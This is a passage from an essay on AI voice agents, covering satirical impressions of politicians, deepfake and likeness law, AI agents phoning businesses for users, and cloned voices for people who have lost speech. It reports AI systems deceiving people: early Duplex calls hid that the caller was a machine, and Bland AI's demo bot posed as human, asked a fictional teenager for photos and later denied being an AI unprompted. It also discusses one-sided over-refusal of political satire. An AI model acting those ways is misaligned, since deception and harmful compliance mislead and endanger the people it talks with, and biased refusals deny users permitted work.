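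A provider can still set a stricter rule for its agent, because the First Amendment restricts only governments. It has good reason to, since its own agent would be speaking to the people who were fooled. But an agent that refused to do a mocking fake of the governor while producing a flattering one would repeat the bias that Mendez found in California's AB 2839. It would also struggle, as the state's lawyer did, to predict whether a joke would harm a campaign.

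The judgment is less useful as a guide to spoken labels. Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke", but he was considering a notice that could fill the whole screen. He also rejected the law's requirement for audio-only material, because it applied only to candidates who had made fakes of themselves. A spoken sentence before a stand-up routine is a much smaller burden, and human impressionists often introduce their characters anyway.

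MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that Mendez also struck down AB 2655, ruling that it conflicts with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. California appealed in September 2025 and filed its opening brief in January 2026. The plaintiffs answered on March 11, and a week later two free-speech groups supported them in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026). The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute lists no ruling on the appeal, and its account of the plaintiffs' answer mentions only AB 2655.

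Other states' laws face similar challenges. Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that in September 2026 a judge in Montana ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking the state's new law.

### A private individual

Suppose the user wants a routine about their landlord. If nobody else is listening, the agent can base it on whatever the user tells it, as a friend would join in the complaining. It shouldn't perform the same routine on a livestream under the landlord's real name.

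*Hustler* limits the legal claims of public figures because ridicule of the powerful is part of political debate, and that reason is much weaker for a landlord. Viewers also know enough about a governor to recognise an exaggeration, but they know nothing about this landlord and may believe he really keeps people's deposits. The agent can offer to invent a landlord with a different name, which preserves nearly all the comedy.

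### Jokes about someone and jokes that borrow them

"Parody" has a narrower meaning in copyright law than in everyday speech, where people often use it for any comic imitation. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a rude version of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" by the rap group 2 Live Crew. The group had offered to pay for permission, but the publisher refused. The Court held that the song could still qualify as fair use, which allows some copying without permission, and that its commercial purpose didn't decide the question on its own.

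Under *Campbell*, a parody comments at least partly on the work it copies, so it has to copy something. Satire that uses a famous work to make fun of something else needs another justification for borrowing it. A parodist may take enough to "conjure up" the original, and how much more is reasonable depends on the purpose. The Court refused to presume that every parody is fair. It told judges to consider whether people could reasonably perceive a parody, without judging the joke's quality.

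The case was about a song, and voices can't be copyrighted, so it doesn't directly answer the question about the governor, but its distinction is still useful. A routine comments on the governor if it shows him dodging questions about his own budget, but it only borrows his fame if it has him complaining about airline food. The agent can perform both in its preset voice, but a user who wanted the governor's voice cloned for the airline jokes would have very little reason to need it. Catchphrases and timing are usually enough to evoke him anyway.

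### Someone who has died

The comedian George Carlin died in 2008. In January 2024 the podcast *Dudesy* released an hour-long special in an imitation of his voice, with jokes about events after his death. The narrator said at the start that the voice wasn't Carlin's. His estate still sued over copyright and the use of his likeness. A spokesperson for one of the hosts then said that the other host, Chad Kultgen, had written the material himself. The parties settled in April 2024, so no court decided whether the special was lawful. The hosts agreed to take it down and not to use Carlin's voice or likeness again without the estate's approval.

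Hardly anyone who heard the introduction could have thought that Carlin had recorded the special. But the estate objected that someone had used his voice to perform material he never chose, and a label doesn't resolve that objection. The special also falls on the weaker side of the *Campbell* distinction, because it mostly borrowed Carlin's persona to joke about current events.

If a user asks what George Carlin might have said about smart fridges, the agent can improvise in its preset voice and make clear that the jokes are new. It should decline to clone his voice unless the provider has verified the estate's permission. The agent should treat a dead politician the same way, although users will have more reasons to ask. Teachers and historians, for example, also want to hear how a president might have argued.

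### What happened with Sora

OpenAI had to apply similar distinctions to millions of users' videos after it launched the video generator Sora 2, with an invitation-only app, at the end of September 2025. From the start, its policy required living people to opt in before anyone could generate their voice or likeness, but the system didn't reliably enforce this. Users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston, who had not opted in, and he alerted the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

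On October 20 OpenAI, Cranston, the union, two talent agencies and the agencies' trade association issued a joint statement, reproduced in SAG-AFTRA (2025). OpenAI expressed regret for "unintentional generations" and said it had strengthened its safeguards. Cranston thanked the company and said he had been worried for all performers, according to Vitrina's *Bryan Cranston, SAG-AFTRA and Agents Applaud Fixes to Open AI’s Sora 2*. The union's national executive director, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, had told NPR (2025) that rightsholders couldn't feasibly find every use of their material. This is a strong argument for an opt-in system, because an opt-out system makes people search for copies of themselves.

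The opt-in rule didn't protect the dead. *OpenAI Tightens Sora Protections to Guard Likenesses and Voices* recounts that the families of Robin Williams, George Carlin and Martin Luther King Jr. raised concerns with OpenAI. On October 17, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had paused depictions of King after his daughter Bernice objected to demeaning videos. In a joint statement with King's estate, OpenAI said there were free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but it let estates and other authorised representatives ask to opt a person out of Sora.

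That arrangement makes some sense as protection against confusion, since viewers are unlikely to mistake a new video of King for today's news. But it fits the free speech argument badly. Satire matters most when its target holds office, and the opt-in rule gave users less freedom to mock sitting politicians than to depict King, because every sitting politician could veto their own appearance.

OpenAI announced the end of Sora on March 24, 2026 (AP, 2026). It closed the app on April 26 and set September 24 as the last day for the developer interface, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. A spokesperson told CBS News that the research team would focus on simulating the physical world to help robotics, and mentioned demand for computing power (*OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*). The spokesperson didn't attribute the shutdown to the disputes over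 likeness. Sora's opt-in system no longer governs a product, so OpenAI's broader ban on unconsented likenesses that could confuse people is now the more relevant rule.

### A clip without its label

Someone watching the livestream could post a twelve-second clip of the governor routine without the introduction, and neither the satirist nor the agent can ensure that a label stays with the clip. Kohls's original post called his Harris video a parody, for example, but Elon Musk reposted it to his much larger audience without saying so.

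This is a further reason to use a stock voice. People who hear the clip without its caption then have some evidence that the speaker isn't the governor, which a clone of his voice wouldn't give them. The agent can also make every line absurd instead of saving the absurdity for the end. If the impression soberly describes a new tax for thirty seconds before revealing that it applies only to ghosts, anyone can post those thirty seconds as a real announcement.

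Sometimes the user asks directly for the dangerous version, such as "fifteen seconds as the governor, serious tone, no introduction". The reason may be innocent; the user might be planning to edit a sketch, for example. The agent can perform the lines and include an audible "this is an AI impression" where an editor couldn't remove it without spoiling the speech. If the user insists on a believable announcement with no label, the agent should decline and offer an obviously comic one.

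### What likeness laws exempt

Legislators have responded to voice cloning with new rights over a person's voice, and most have tried to leave room for parody. Tennessee's ELVIS Act took effect in July 2024. In April 2025, members of Congress reintroduced the NO FAKES bill, which would create a national right over digital replicas. Altman repeated OpenAI's support for the bill in the joint statement with Cranston. The Danish government published a draft amendment to its copyright law in 2025.

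| Law or proposal | What kind of voice does it cover? | How does it treat parody? |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act (2024) | Any sound that people can readily identify as a particular person, whether real or simulated | Exempts satire and parody to the extent that the First Amendment protects them |
| NO FAKES bill (2025 version) | A highly realistic computer-generated replica of an identifiable person | Exempts "bona fide" satire and parody, but not sexually explicit replicas |
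| Danish draft (2025) | A realistic digital imitation of a person | Exempts satire, parody and criticism of the powerful, unless the imitation is misinformation that seriously endangers others' rights or interests |
| California's AB 2839 (2024, struck down) | Election media that a reasonable person would take as authentic | Exempted parody only with a prescribed disclaimer |

Tennessee's definition covers a simulated voice as well as the person's own, so it avoids the gap that Midler encountered in California's statute. It is also the broadest of the four, and a very close impression in a stock voice might fall within it. Its exception gives satirists little beyond what the Constitution already guarantees, so a comedian there would have to predict how a court would apply cases like *Hustler*. The NO FAKES bill and the Danish draft both require realism, so most stock-voice impressions would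 fall outside them even without the parody exception.

The Danish exception is the most useful model for an agent, because it depends partly on what could happen to people who believe the imitation. It would probably cover a prime minister's cloned voice giving a ridiculous speech, but probably not a cloned voice announcing that hospitals had closed, even if its author called it satire.

Since January 2025, a separate California law, AB 1836, has generally required an estate's consent before anyone uses a digital replica of a dead celebrity in a film or recording, with exceptions that include satire and parody. If someone released the *Dudesy* special today, the hosts would probably rely on that exception, and a court might finally have to decide whether a comedian's imagined new material counts as parody of him.

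### Whether refusals shield the powerful

A politician can already afford lawyers and advertising. If the largest AI companies also refuse to imitate his voice, they take a cheap and effective form of ridicule away from people who have neither. The history that the Supreme Court recounted in *Hustler* strengthens this objection. Cartoonists had exploited Lincoln's gangling posture, Theodore Roosevelt's teeth and Franklin Roosevelt's jutting jaw, and the Court thought political debate would have been considerably poorer without such cartoons. A voice is a physical trait too, so it seems arbitrary to let satirists draw a politician's jaw but not imitate how he speaks.

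The agent can exaggerate the governor's drawl in its preset voice. The dictionary definition that the Court used describes a caricature as a "deliberately distorted" imitation. Cartoonists drew Roosevelt's teeth bigger than they were, which made the joke and helped readers recognize it as one. A voice clone aims for accuracy, which is more useful for deception than for caricature.

The default against voice clones does weaken some satire. Kohls's video was funny to its audience because Harris seemed to be making the confessions herself, in a convincing voice and with a straight face. A stock voice would have weakened that effect. Kohls could have hired a human mimic, but many satirists can't. A provider could reduce this loss by reviewing satirists' requests individually and building an audible label into each clip. It would then have to decide who counts as a satirist, and politicians would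 certainly complain about its choices. If there is no such exception, the default is defensible only because so much of the comedy works without clones.

That defence fails if the agent also refuses to perform the routine in a stock voice. A model that has learned to avoid both politicians and real people may decline as soon as a user names the governor, and then the objection is correct, because the refusal protects only him. Testers can check for this by requesting the same routine about politicians from different parties and comparing how often the agent agrees to mock an official with how often it agrees to praise one.

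## Case: phoning a business on the user's behalf

Maria has booked a table for seven o'clock and wants to come at half past seven, but the restaurant only takes changes by phone. She asks a voice agent to call and move the booking. The agent should agree. Delegation with disclosure is enough here, so it can say that it is an AI calling for Maria and ask for the later time.

Maria's consent is simple here because she is both the user and the named person. The harder questions concern the clerk, who may think Maria herself is calling and who never agreed to talk to a machine.

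### A call from start to finish

Google launched Call for Me, a feature of its Gemini assistant, on September 24, 2026. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Google's new Call for Me feature does exactly what it sounds like* that it began as a preview for paying US subscribers with a Pixel 11 phone and a test version of Google's phone app.

Maria first tells Gemini what she wants, including any alternatives she would accept. *Gemini Can Now Make Phone Calls for You, Canada Has to Wait* (Blake, 2026) describes the next steps, based on Google's support document. Gemini shows her a summary of the task, the number it will dial and the information it will share, and calls only after she taps a button. What she approves with that tap defines the agent's authority. The tap is also fairly good evidence that the request comes from Maria, since it is made on her phone and account, although a thief with her unlocked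 phone could tap the same button.

Gemini then calls from Maria's number, over her mobile connection. It first says that it is an AI assistant calling on her behalf, gives her name, and says that it is recording the call. The clerk needs her name to find the booking. The recording notice also has a legal purpose, because some states, including California, generally require everyone on a confidential call to consent to being recorded.

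If the agent calls from Maria's number and the restaurant has saved her as a contact, its phone may display "Maria" before anyone speaks. The number is hers, so this isn't spoofing, but the clerk will reasonably expect to hear her. The agent has to correct that expectation in its spoken disclosure.

During the call, Maria can read a live transcript, listen in, or tap "Take over" and speak for herself. If she takes over, Gemini announces the change before it leaves the call. Otherwise, the clerk might not know whether Maria or the software had just agreed to a cancellation fee. After the call, Maria gets a summary and can check the full transcript and recording.

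According to Blake, Call for Me won't call emergency services, complete financial transactions or make telemarketing calls. It also won't share passwords, card details or health information. Google limits how many calls a user can make per day, which mostly protects the people who answer. Phoning forty restaurants about the same Saturday night takes a person an hour or more. Using an agent takes the caller almost no time, but it still takes up the time of forty clerks.

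In November Google brought calling to Tasks, the part of Gemini that carries out errands. Steele (2026) reports in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free* that Tasks became free in six countries on November 17. But Woodward (2026), a Google vice president, says in *Put Gemini to work for you* that the new features start in the United States. He had Gemini phone two car dealerships at once about a service appointment. Gemini waited on hold, booked a time and added it to his calendar in under five minutes, according to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026).

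GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026) explains how the Tasks version of Gemini handles a counteroffer. This version can call only verified US businesses, and users again approve a brief first. If the brief says that 7:30 is acceptable, Gemini can take a table at 7:30. If the restaurant wants a deposit, Gemini can't pay or read out a card number. When a request falls outside the brief, Gemini ends the call and reports back. A sensible human assistant would do much the same, but would probably also tell the clerk that Maria might call back.

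Businesses can opt out of the calls, according to Newsroom America. Google's help page on the automated calls it makes for Search and Maps customers explains that whoever answers can say "Please stop calling my business", or the owner can change a setting in the firm's Google profile. An opt-out that Google maintains matters even more for calls from the user's own number, because a restaurant that blocked the number would also block Maria.

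### Duplex and the missing introduction

Google's calling agents haven't always disclosed that they were automated. In May 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, its automated calling system, with recordings of calls to a hair salon and a restaurant. TechRadar's *Android user?* reported that Duplex could insert pauses and "uh-huhs" to make the person who answered think it was human. In the salon recording, Duplex said it was calling for a client but didn't say it was a computer.

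The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called the Duplex demonstration "horrifying". In the original announcement, *Google Duplex*, Google Research said it had made the system sound natural so that the conversation would be comfortable. It also promised to be clear about "the intent of the call" and said it would experiment with how to do so. But a system can make clear that it is calling to book a haircut while hiding that it is a machine. TechRadar's *What is Google Duplex?* reports that Google soon confirmed Duplex would identify itself at the start of a call. In a later demonstration for Digital Trends, Duplex also said that it was recording.

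The main problem was that the caller didn't say it was an AI, not that it sounded natural. A caller can say a short "mm-hmm" to show it is still listening, which is useful even when the clerk knows the caller is an AI. If the clerk hasn't been told, the same sound gives them reason to believe, wrongly, that the caller is human.

Disclosure also has to stay accurate if the speaker changes. In May 2019 the *New York Times* reported that people in a call centre started about a quarter of Duplex calls, and that workers had to step in on about 15% of the automated ones. The introduction "I'm an automated assistant" is false if a worker is reading it, and stops being true if a worker takes over during the call.

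Google Research's *How Google Duplex evolved to also call businesses for you in Gemini*, published on November 20, 2026, says that Duplex has worked behind the scenes in many Google products since 2018 and is now part of Tasks. Duplex has become much more flexible since then. According to GeekRadar, early versions needed many new examples for each line of business, while the current one can work from a written description of the job. People can ask a more flexible agent many more things that its designers didn't script, including who it is.

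### Calling tools from other companies

Meta's assistant, Muse, can also phone US businesses, and Blake notes that people in Canada can use it. OpenAI and xAI sell voice models that developers can connect to phone lines to build calling agents. The developer largely decides how such an agent opens a call. OpenAI's usage policies forbid impersonation but don't require every agent to say that it is an AI, so a developer could leave that out and still argue that the agent had made no false claim.

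In June 2024 *Wired* reported on Bland AI, a start-up that sells calling agents to businesses. The reporters told its demonstration bot to pose as a human working for a children's skin clinic and to ask a fictional 14-year-old patient for photographs of her thigh, and it complied. In later tests the bot denied being an AI without being told to.

The second result is more worrying for ordinary errands. A developer who doesn't want to deceive anyone may still forget to tell the model how to answer "are you a real person?" If the model has learned to talk like a human call-centre worker, it may say yes. The provider should therefore train the model to answer truthfully and not let a developer's script override this.

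### "Am I speaking with Maria?"

An agent speaks for Maria when it passes on what she wants, and it speaks as Maria when it leads the listener to think that she is on the line. It can say "I" in both cases. "I'd like to move the reservation" is fine after the agent has clearly introduced itself, but misleading if the clerk has just said "Hi, Maria!" and the agent hasn't corrected him.

Suppose the restaurant is noisy and the clerk misses the introduction. He sees Maria's name on the screen and asks, "Am I speaking with Maria?" The agent replies, "No, I'm an AI assistant calling for Maria. She has a table for two at seven, and she'd like to move it to seven thirty." The clerk says seven thirty is full, but he has a table at eight. Maria hasn't approved eight, so the agent says it will have to check with her. The clerk offers to hold the table for ten minutes.

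Answering "yes" would have been impersonation even with Maria's permission, although it would have saved a few seconds and the restaurant would have offered the same table.

If the clerk asks whether the caller is Maria, some true answers are nearly as bad as a false yes. "I'm calling about Maria's reservation" avoids the question, and most clerks would take it as a yes. "This is Maria's assistant" is accurate about the delegation, but most people would picture a human. The agent should say no and then say it is an AI. If the clerk passes the phone to a manager who didn't hear the introduction, the agent should identify itself again without waiting to be asked.

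A restaurant that asks "Is this Maria?" is usually just trying to find the booking, but at a clinic the answer may determine what the receptionist is allowed to say. US health privacy rules require clinics to verify who is asking for a patient's information and whether that person is entitled to it. If the agent says yes, the receptionist might mention a test result, and the agent would have obtained private information by deception even if Maria was entitled to hear it. The agent could truthfully answer, "No, I'm an AI assistant calling for Maria. I'd only like to move her appointment, and she can phone you herself about anything medical." If the receptionist asks for a date of birth, the agent should give it only if Maria approved sharing it.

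When a bank asks "Is this Maria?", it is deciding whether to give the caller access to her account. The agent should say, "No, I'm an AI assistant calling for Maria. I can ask about your opening hours, or I can bring her onto the call." It shouldn't answer security questions as if it were Maria. If it recites her password and her mother's maiden name, it is telling the bank that it is Maria, even if it never says so. It makes the same claim if it plays a clone of her voice to a system that recognises customers by voice.

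The agent should take the same care with automated menus, which Gemini can navigate. A bank's menu may include the option "press 1 if you are the account holder". No human receives the answer at that moment, but the bank's software may pass it to an employee who relies on it. The agent should choose another option or ask Maria to take over.

This makes the agent less useful for the calls that people most dislike making. The agent may hand the call back to Maria after an hour on hold with her bank. Banks could solve much of this problem by letting customers register an agent in advance and limit what it can do, as many already do for relatives and accountants. Then the agent could say that it isn't Maria and still handle some of her requests.

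### Whether the law of agency permits hiding

A large body of law deals with what people must reveal when they do business on someone else's behalf. Its terms are easy to confuse with those used for AI. In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, called the principal, in dealings with a third party. Here Maria would be the principal and the restaurant would be the third party.

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, distinguishes principals by what the third party knows:

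- A principal is disclosed if the third party knows that the agent is acting for someone and knows who it is. The contract is then between the principal and the third party, and the agent normally isn't bound by it.
- A principal is unidentified if the third party knows only that there is one. The agent is normally bound as well.
- A principal is undisclosed if the third party thinks that the agent is acting alone. The agent is bound, and usually so is the principal.

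Call for Me's opening makes Maria a disclosed principal. Some of Google's other calls may leave the customer unidentified. Since November 2025, people in the US have been able to ask Google to phone local shops and check what they have in stock (Google, 2025). For a similar service that checks prices, Google says the details it shares "may include your name", although a shop has little need for a name to quote the price of a haircut.

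Acting for an undisclosed principal, the third category, is generally legal. In the 1960s Walt Disney's company bought thousands of acres in Florida through companies with unfamiliar names, because landowners would have raised their prices if they had known who was buying. Someone could argue that if a human agent may conceal that Disney is the buyer, a voice agent may conceal that it is an AI.

The argument fails partly because the law lets an agent stay silent about the principal but gives much less latitude for lies. Under the *Restatement*, a third party can cancel the contract if the agent falsely denied having a principal and either the agent or the principal had notice that the third party wouldn't have dealt with that principal. An agent that answers "yes" to "Am I speaking with Maria?" is giving a false answer, which goes beyond staying silent.

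The law also protects a third party who doesn't know whom an agent represents by binding the agent to the contract. A landowner who has never heard of Disney can therefore still sue the company that signed. But a restaurant can't sue a voice agent. The *Restatement*'s commentary says that a computer program can't be a legal agent and treats it as an instrument of the person using it. Maria is therefore likely to be bound by what the software agrees to within its instructions, much as if she had sent a letter.

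A human-sounding AI misleads the clerk into thinking the caller is a person. Agency law's rules on undisclosed principals deal with a different omission, in which an agent doesn't reveal whom they are acting for. Those rules developed when every agent who could hold a conversation was human, so the absence of a rule about AI callers isn't permission to mislead the clerk.

The English case *Said v Butt* (1920) suggests a limit that should apply even to lawful concealment. A theatre had refused to sell Said a ticket for an opening night because he had criticised its management. He had a friend buy one without mentioning him, and the theatre turned him away at the door. The court held that he had no contract, since the theatre would not knowingly have sold him the ticket. A restaurant that has opted out of AI calls is in a somewhat similar position, because an agent that poses as a human gets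 around its refusal.

There is an argument for letting the agent claim to be Maria when it books her a table. The restaurant gets the customer it expected, and she is responsible for turning up, so it may have little to complain about under contract law. The case for disclosure here depends more on the clerk, who might speak differently to a machine that records the call, or prefer not to speak to a machine at all.

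### What disclosure laws require

Laws written specifically for AI and automated calls differ in whom they protect. Several don't cover Maria's call because legislators were mainly thinking of companies that use bots on customers.

| Rule | In force since | What it requires | Does it cover Maria's call to the restaurant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | August 2, 2026 | Providers must design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious | Yes, if the call takes place in the EU |
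| US robocall law, as the FCC read it in its ruling on AI voices | February 8, 2024 | An AI voice counts as "artificial", so many calls to mobile and home phones need prior consent | Consent is probably unnecessary for a business landline, but may be needed for a mobile |
| California's bot law | July 1, 2019 | Nobody may hide a bot's nature online in order to deceive people into a sale or influence a vote | Probably not, because it concerns online communication |
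| Utah's AI disclosure law | May 2024, narrowed in May 2025 | A business using generative AI must say so if a consumer clearly asks | No, because Maria is the consumer |
| Maine's chatbot law | September 2025 | A business may not let a chatbot pass as human to consumers without telling them | Probably not, for the same reason |

Article 50 is the best fit. It puts the duty on the company that provides the system, so it doesn't matter that Maria is a private person using it to arrange dinner. The disclosure must be clear and come no later than the first interaction, which on a phone call means the opening words. The exception for obvious cases can't help a natural-sounding agent much, because listeners in the experiments on cloned and synthetic voices often mistook them for human.

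The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, the American robocall law, restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". Companies had wondered whether a conversational AI counted, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone calls, ruled in February 2024 that it does. The ruling came weeks after the robocall that imitated Joe Biden, but it applies to any AI-generated voice, not just clones.

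Whether Maria's agent needs consent to call therefore depends partly on what kind of phone the restaurant uses. The consent rule covers mobile phones and home lines but generally not ordinary business landlines. But a plumber who works alone may use one mobile for everything, so calling it could require consent. It's also unclear who would be responsible for such a call. In a 2015 order about messaging apps, the FCC looked at who decided to send the message, to whom and when. By that reasoning, Maria might be the legal caller instead of Google, because she chose the number and tapped the button.

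FCC rules also require artificial-voice messages to state at the beginning who is responsible for the call, but not that the voice is artificial. Article 50 and Anthropic's disclosure rule require the agent to disclose that it is an AI, but not whom it works for. Call for Me's introduction includes both disclosures.

In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose AI-generated voices at the start of a call. It also proposed an exemption for people with speech or hearing disabilities who use these voices on the phone. Both were still proposals at the end of 2025. The February ruling has become less secure, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) that trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the robocall law. A judge could decide that Congress didn't mean the 1991 law to cover an AI that converses.

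State robocall laws also limit these calls. Fortune (2019) listed seven states where Duplex wasn't available, and a Google spokesperson said the company wanted to respect local and state laws. Google's help page for Search and Maps calls still lists five of them as excluded: Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska. Kentucky and Texas are no longer on the list. Google doesn't say which statutes concern it, but Minnesota's, for example, generally requires either the recipient's earlier consent or a live operator who asks for consent before an automated message plays.

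### What honesty costs the caller

Companies have a commercial reason to resist disclosing that a caller is a bot, and the best-known experiment supports it. Luo, Tong, Fang and Qu (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to sales calls from a voice bot or a human. When the bot didn't reveal what it was, it sold as well as proficient salespeople and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When it said at the start that it was a bot, purchases fell by 79.7%. Customers became curt with it and thought it knew less and cared less, although its script was the same.

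That effect is very large, but it probably overstates the problem for Maria. The people in the experiment hadn't asked for a sales call and had good reason to look for an excuse to end it, whereas a restaurant usually wants the booking. The study also dates from 2019, when few people had had a useful conversation with a machine.

Listeners are more patient when they want something from the call. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) studied about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines, some of whom were interviewed by a voice agent. About 5% of these ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI. When applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI over a human recruiter. But a busy restaurant clerk risks only one booking by hanging up, whereas an applicant may lose a job, so the rate for restaurants could well be higher than 5%. Neither experiment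 tested a customer's agent calling a business, and GeekRadar notes that Google's research post gives no success rate for bookings at noisy restaurants.

Hiding the AI can damage trust if the listener finds out. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments on trust in people who used AI at work, such as professors and analysts. People who disclosed their AI use were trusted less than those who said nothing, but people exposed by someone else were trusted least. The experiments covered written and creative work, not phone calls. Still, a clerk who realises during a call that "Maria" is software may hang up, and may do the same to the next few callers with smooth voices.

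Luo and colleagues' result also supports disclosure, because it means many customers bought something they would have declined if they had known who was selling it. A provider can reduce hang-ups honestly by keeping the introduction short and getting to the point. "Hi, I'm an AI assistant calling for Maria Lopez on a recorded line, about her table tonight" takes about six seconds and tells the clerk that a real customer is involved. Maria can take over if the clerk would rather talk to her.

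### Calls to friends and family

Google may be planning to let Gemini phone people whom the user knows. *Forget booking restaurant reservations* (Schenck, 2026) describes unfinished screens in Google's software that use "Mom" and "John" as examples. Gemini would mostly deliver messages or ask simple questions and report the answers, and the people it called could opt out. Google hasn't announced the feature and may never release it.

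The same introduction would be easier to miss on these calls. A clerk cares mainly about the booking and has probably never heard Maria's voice, but Maria's mother will see her daughter's number and expect to hear her. She may not take in the words "AI assistant" for the first few seconds, particularly if she is old or worried about bad news. The agent should wait for a sign that she has understood before it delivers the message, and stop if she keeps calling it Maria.

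Maria's mother may also say things that a clerk wouldn't. If the agent asks whether she is free on Sunday, she might explain that she is waiting for biopsy results. She would mean this for her daughter, but the agent would put it in a transcript. A recording notice at the start of the call is fair warning only if she still remembers it. For a personal call, the agent could pass on the message and suggest that Maria ring back, without recording anything.

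The legal position also changes, because the robocall law's consent rule covers a mother's mobile but generally not a restaurant's landline. Maria's mother gave Maria her number, but that probably doesn't count as agreeing to calls from an artificial voice. An opt-out would let her object only after the first call. Google could instead ask for her consent by text message before Gemini phones her, which would also give her time to ask Maria why she isn't making the call herself.

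## Case: a person who wants the agent to use their own cloned voice

Some people ask an agent to talk for them because they can no longer speak. Motor neurone disease (MND), which Americans usually call ALS, can take away a person's speech while leaving most of their thinking intact. Suppose Daniel, a teacher with MND, wants his agent to talk to his family, his doctor and his pharmacy in a clone of his old voice. The agent should agree once the provider has checked that the voice is his. Who chooses the words then determines what the agent may say in that voice.

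### Speaking again in a lost voice

Jennifer Wexton, then a US Representative from Virginia, learned in 2023 that she had progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare brain disease that affects speech. By May 2024 she was addressing the House through ordinary text-to-speech software, and by July she had a clone of her own voice. The Columbian's *A neurological disorder stole her voice* describes her first interview using the clone. She typed out her thoughts, moved the text around with a stylus and pressed play, which took so long that the Associated Press sent her a few questions in advance. Wexton was open about the tool and called it a "very impressive AI recreation of my voice" in remarks quoted by Michigan Public (2024).

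Sarah Ezekiel lost her speech to MND at 34, and her two children grew up hearing her through a machine with a robotic voice. Twenty-five years later, software recreated her real voice from eight seconds of scratchy audio, according to the BBC's *MND left her without a voice*. Other people clone their voices earlier in the illness. Mike, a consultant profiled in the MND Association's *June 2026 Special Days* (2026), first noticed a change in his voice while recording a video message and later cloned it with ElevenLabs.

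Brain implants have made this kind of speech much faster. Casey Harrell, who has ALS, uses an experimental implant that picks up signals from his brain as he tries to talk. Software turns them into words on a screen and can read them aloud in a clone of his voice made from old recordings. Ya Libnan's *AI helped a man with ALS speak nearly two million words* (2026) reports that in just under two years he spent over 3,800 hours using it at home, at an average of 56 words a minute. That is perhaps a third of the speed of ordinary conversation. In November, The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) described newer work in which researchers decoded a 46-year-old man's brain signals into intelligible speech without first turning them into text, with a delay of 10 milliseconds.

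In all these cases the user is the named person, and the words are their own. If Wexton's clone says "I'm Jennifer Wexton", that is true. A listener may be wrong about how she produced the sound, but not about who is talking. So the clone isn't impersonating anyone, and Daniel can use one too without announcing it on every call. He may want to mention it anyway, because a clerk who hears a long silence while he types might hang up.

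People who can speak also ask for clones of their own voices, for example to narrate videos. Their reasons are weaker than Daniel's because they lose less by using a stock voice, but the same checks would work for both.

### Who chooses the words

OpenAI lets eligible customers create a custom voice from a recording, and its documentation gives two examples of how to use one. The first instructs the model to "Read the user's text aloud without adding commentary." The second begins "You are a helpful voice assistant." The same clone would work in both, so a developer need only change a sentence to turn a speech aid into an agent that chooses its own words. Google Cloud's *Voice cloning* also describes how approved customers can give a conversational agent a cloned voice.

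With the first instruction, Daniel is speaking through a tool, while with the second, the model composes replies that he may never have seen. Useful arrangements exist between the two. Daniel might type "late sorry start without me" and have the agent turn it into a polite sentence, or the agent might suggest three replies and let him pick one with his eyes. In either case, the sentence is his if he can read it and reject it before the listener hears it. But if the agent answers his sister's next question without prompting from him, the answer is the agent's, however well it has learned his habits.

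Daniel has good reasons to want the faster version. Typing is slow, and people tend to talk over someone who takes forty seconds to reply. He may not care how a call to the pharmacy is worded. Such a call is ordinary delegation, so the agent can handle it if it says that it is an AI calling for Daniel.

### Evidence that the voice belongs to the user

A model can't establish through conversation that a cloned voice is the user's own. The provider should check this when somebody creates the clone, and let the agent use only clones that have passed. If a user uploads a clip during a conversation and says "this is me", the agent should direct them to that process and keep using its preset voice.

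The table ranks the main consent signals from the easiest to fake to the hardest.

| Consent signal | What it shows | How someone could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's statement | Someone said that they had permission | By lying |
| A ticked box | The user accepted a legal declaration | By lying, with slightly more legal risk |
| An uploaded release | A signed document exists | By forging it, or reusing one signed for another purpose |
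| A recorded consent sentence with fixed wording | A voice said those words at some point | By preparing the sentence in advance with another cloning service |
| A random sentence, matched to the sample | Someone with a very similar voice answered just now | By generating the sentence quickly with another clone |
| A random sentence plus a verified identity | The same, and the provider knows whom to pursue | By combining a clone with stolen or borrowed documents |

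A verified identity is much less useful alone. It shows who holds the account, but a fraudster with a genuine passport can still upload Ben's voice. For Daniel's purposes, the provider needs evidence that the person asking is the person in the sample, and hardly needs to know his name.

Several large companies require a recorded statement of consent before they clone a voice. OpenAI requires the speaker to read, word for word, "I am the owner of this voice" and a statement of consent, and it rejects a sample from a different speaker. Google Cloud requires almost the same sentence and doesn't let customers substitute their own, according to its *Chirp 3* documentation. Microsoft makes speakers state their own name and the name of the company that will use the voice, then uses the recording to check that they are the person in the sample. Naming the company is an improvement because a recording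 made for one firm can't be used by another. Microsoft also screens customers, who have to apply for access before they can clone anyone, according to its *MAI Voice 1 Model Card*.

A fraudster can prepare a recording of a fixed sentence in advance, so some companies use an unpredictable one. ElevenLabs' *Create a perfect digital copy of your voice* explains that, for its higher-quality "professional" clones, the company shows the speaker a text to read aloud within 10 seconds and compares the result with the uploaded voice. After five failures, the speaker has to ask staff for a manual check.

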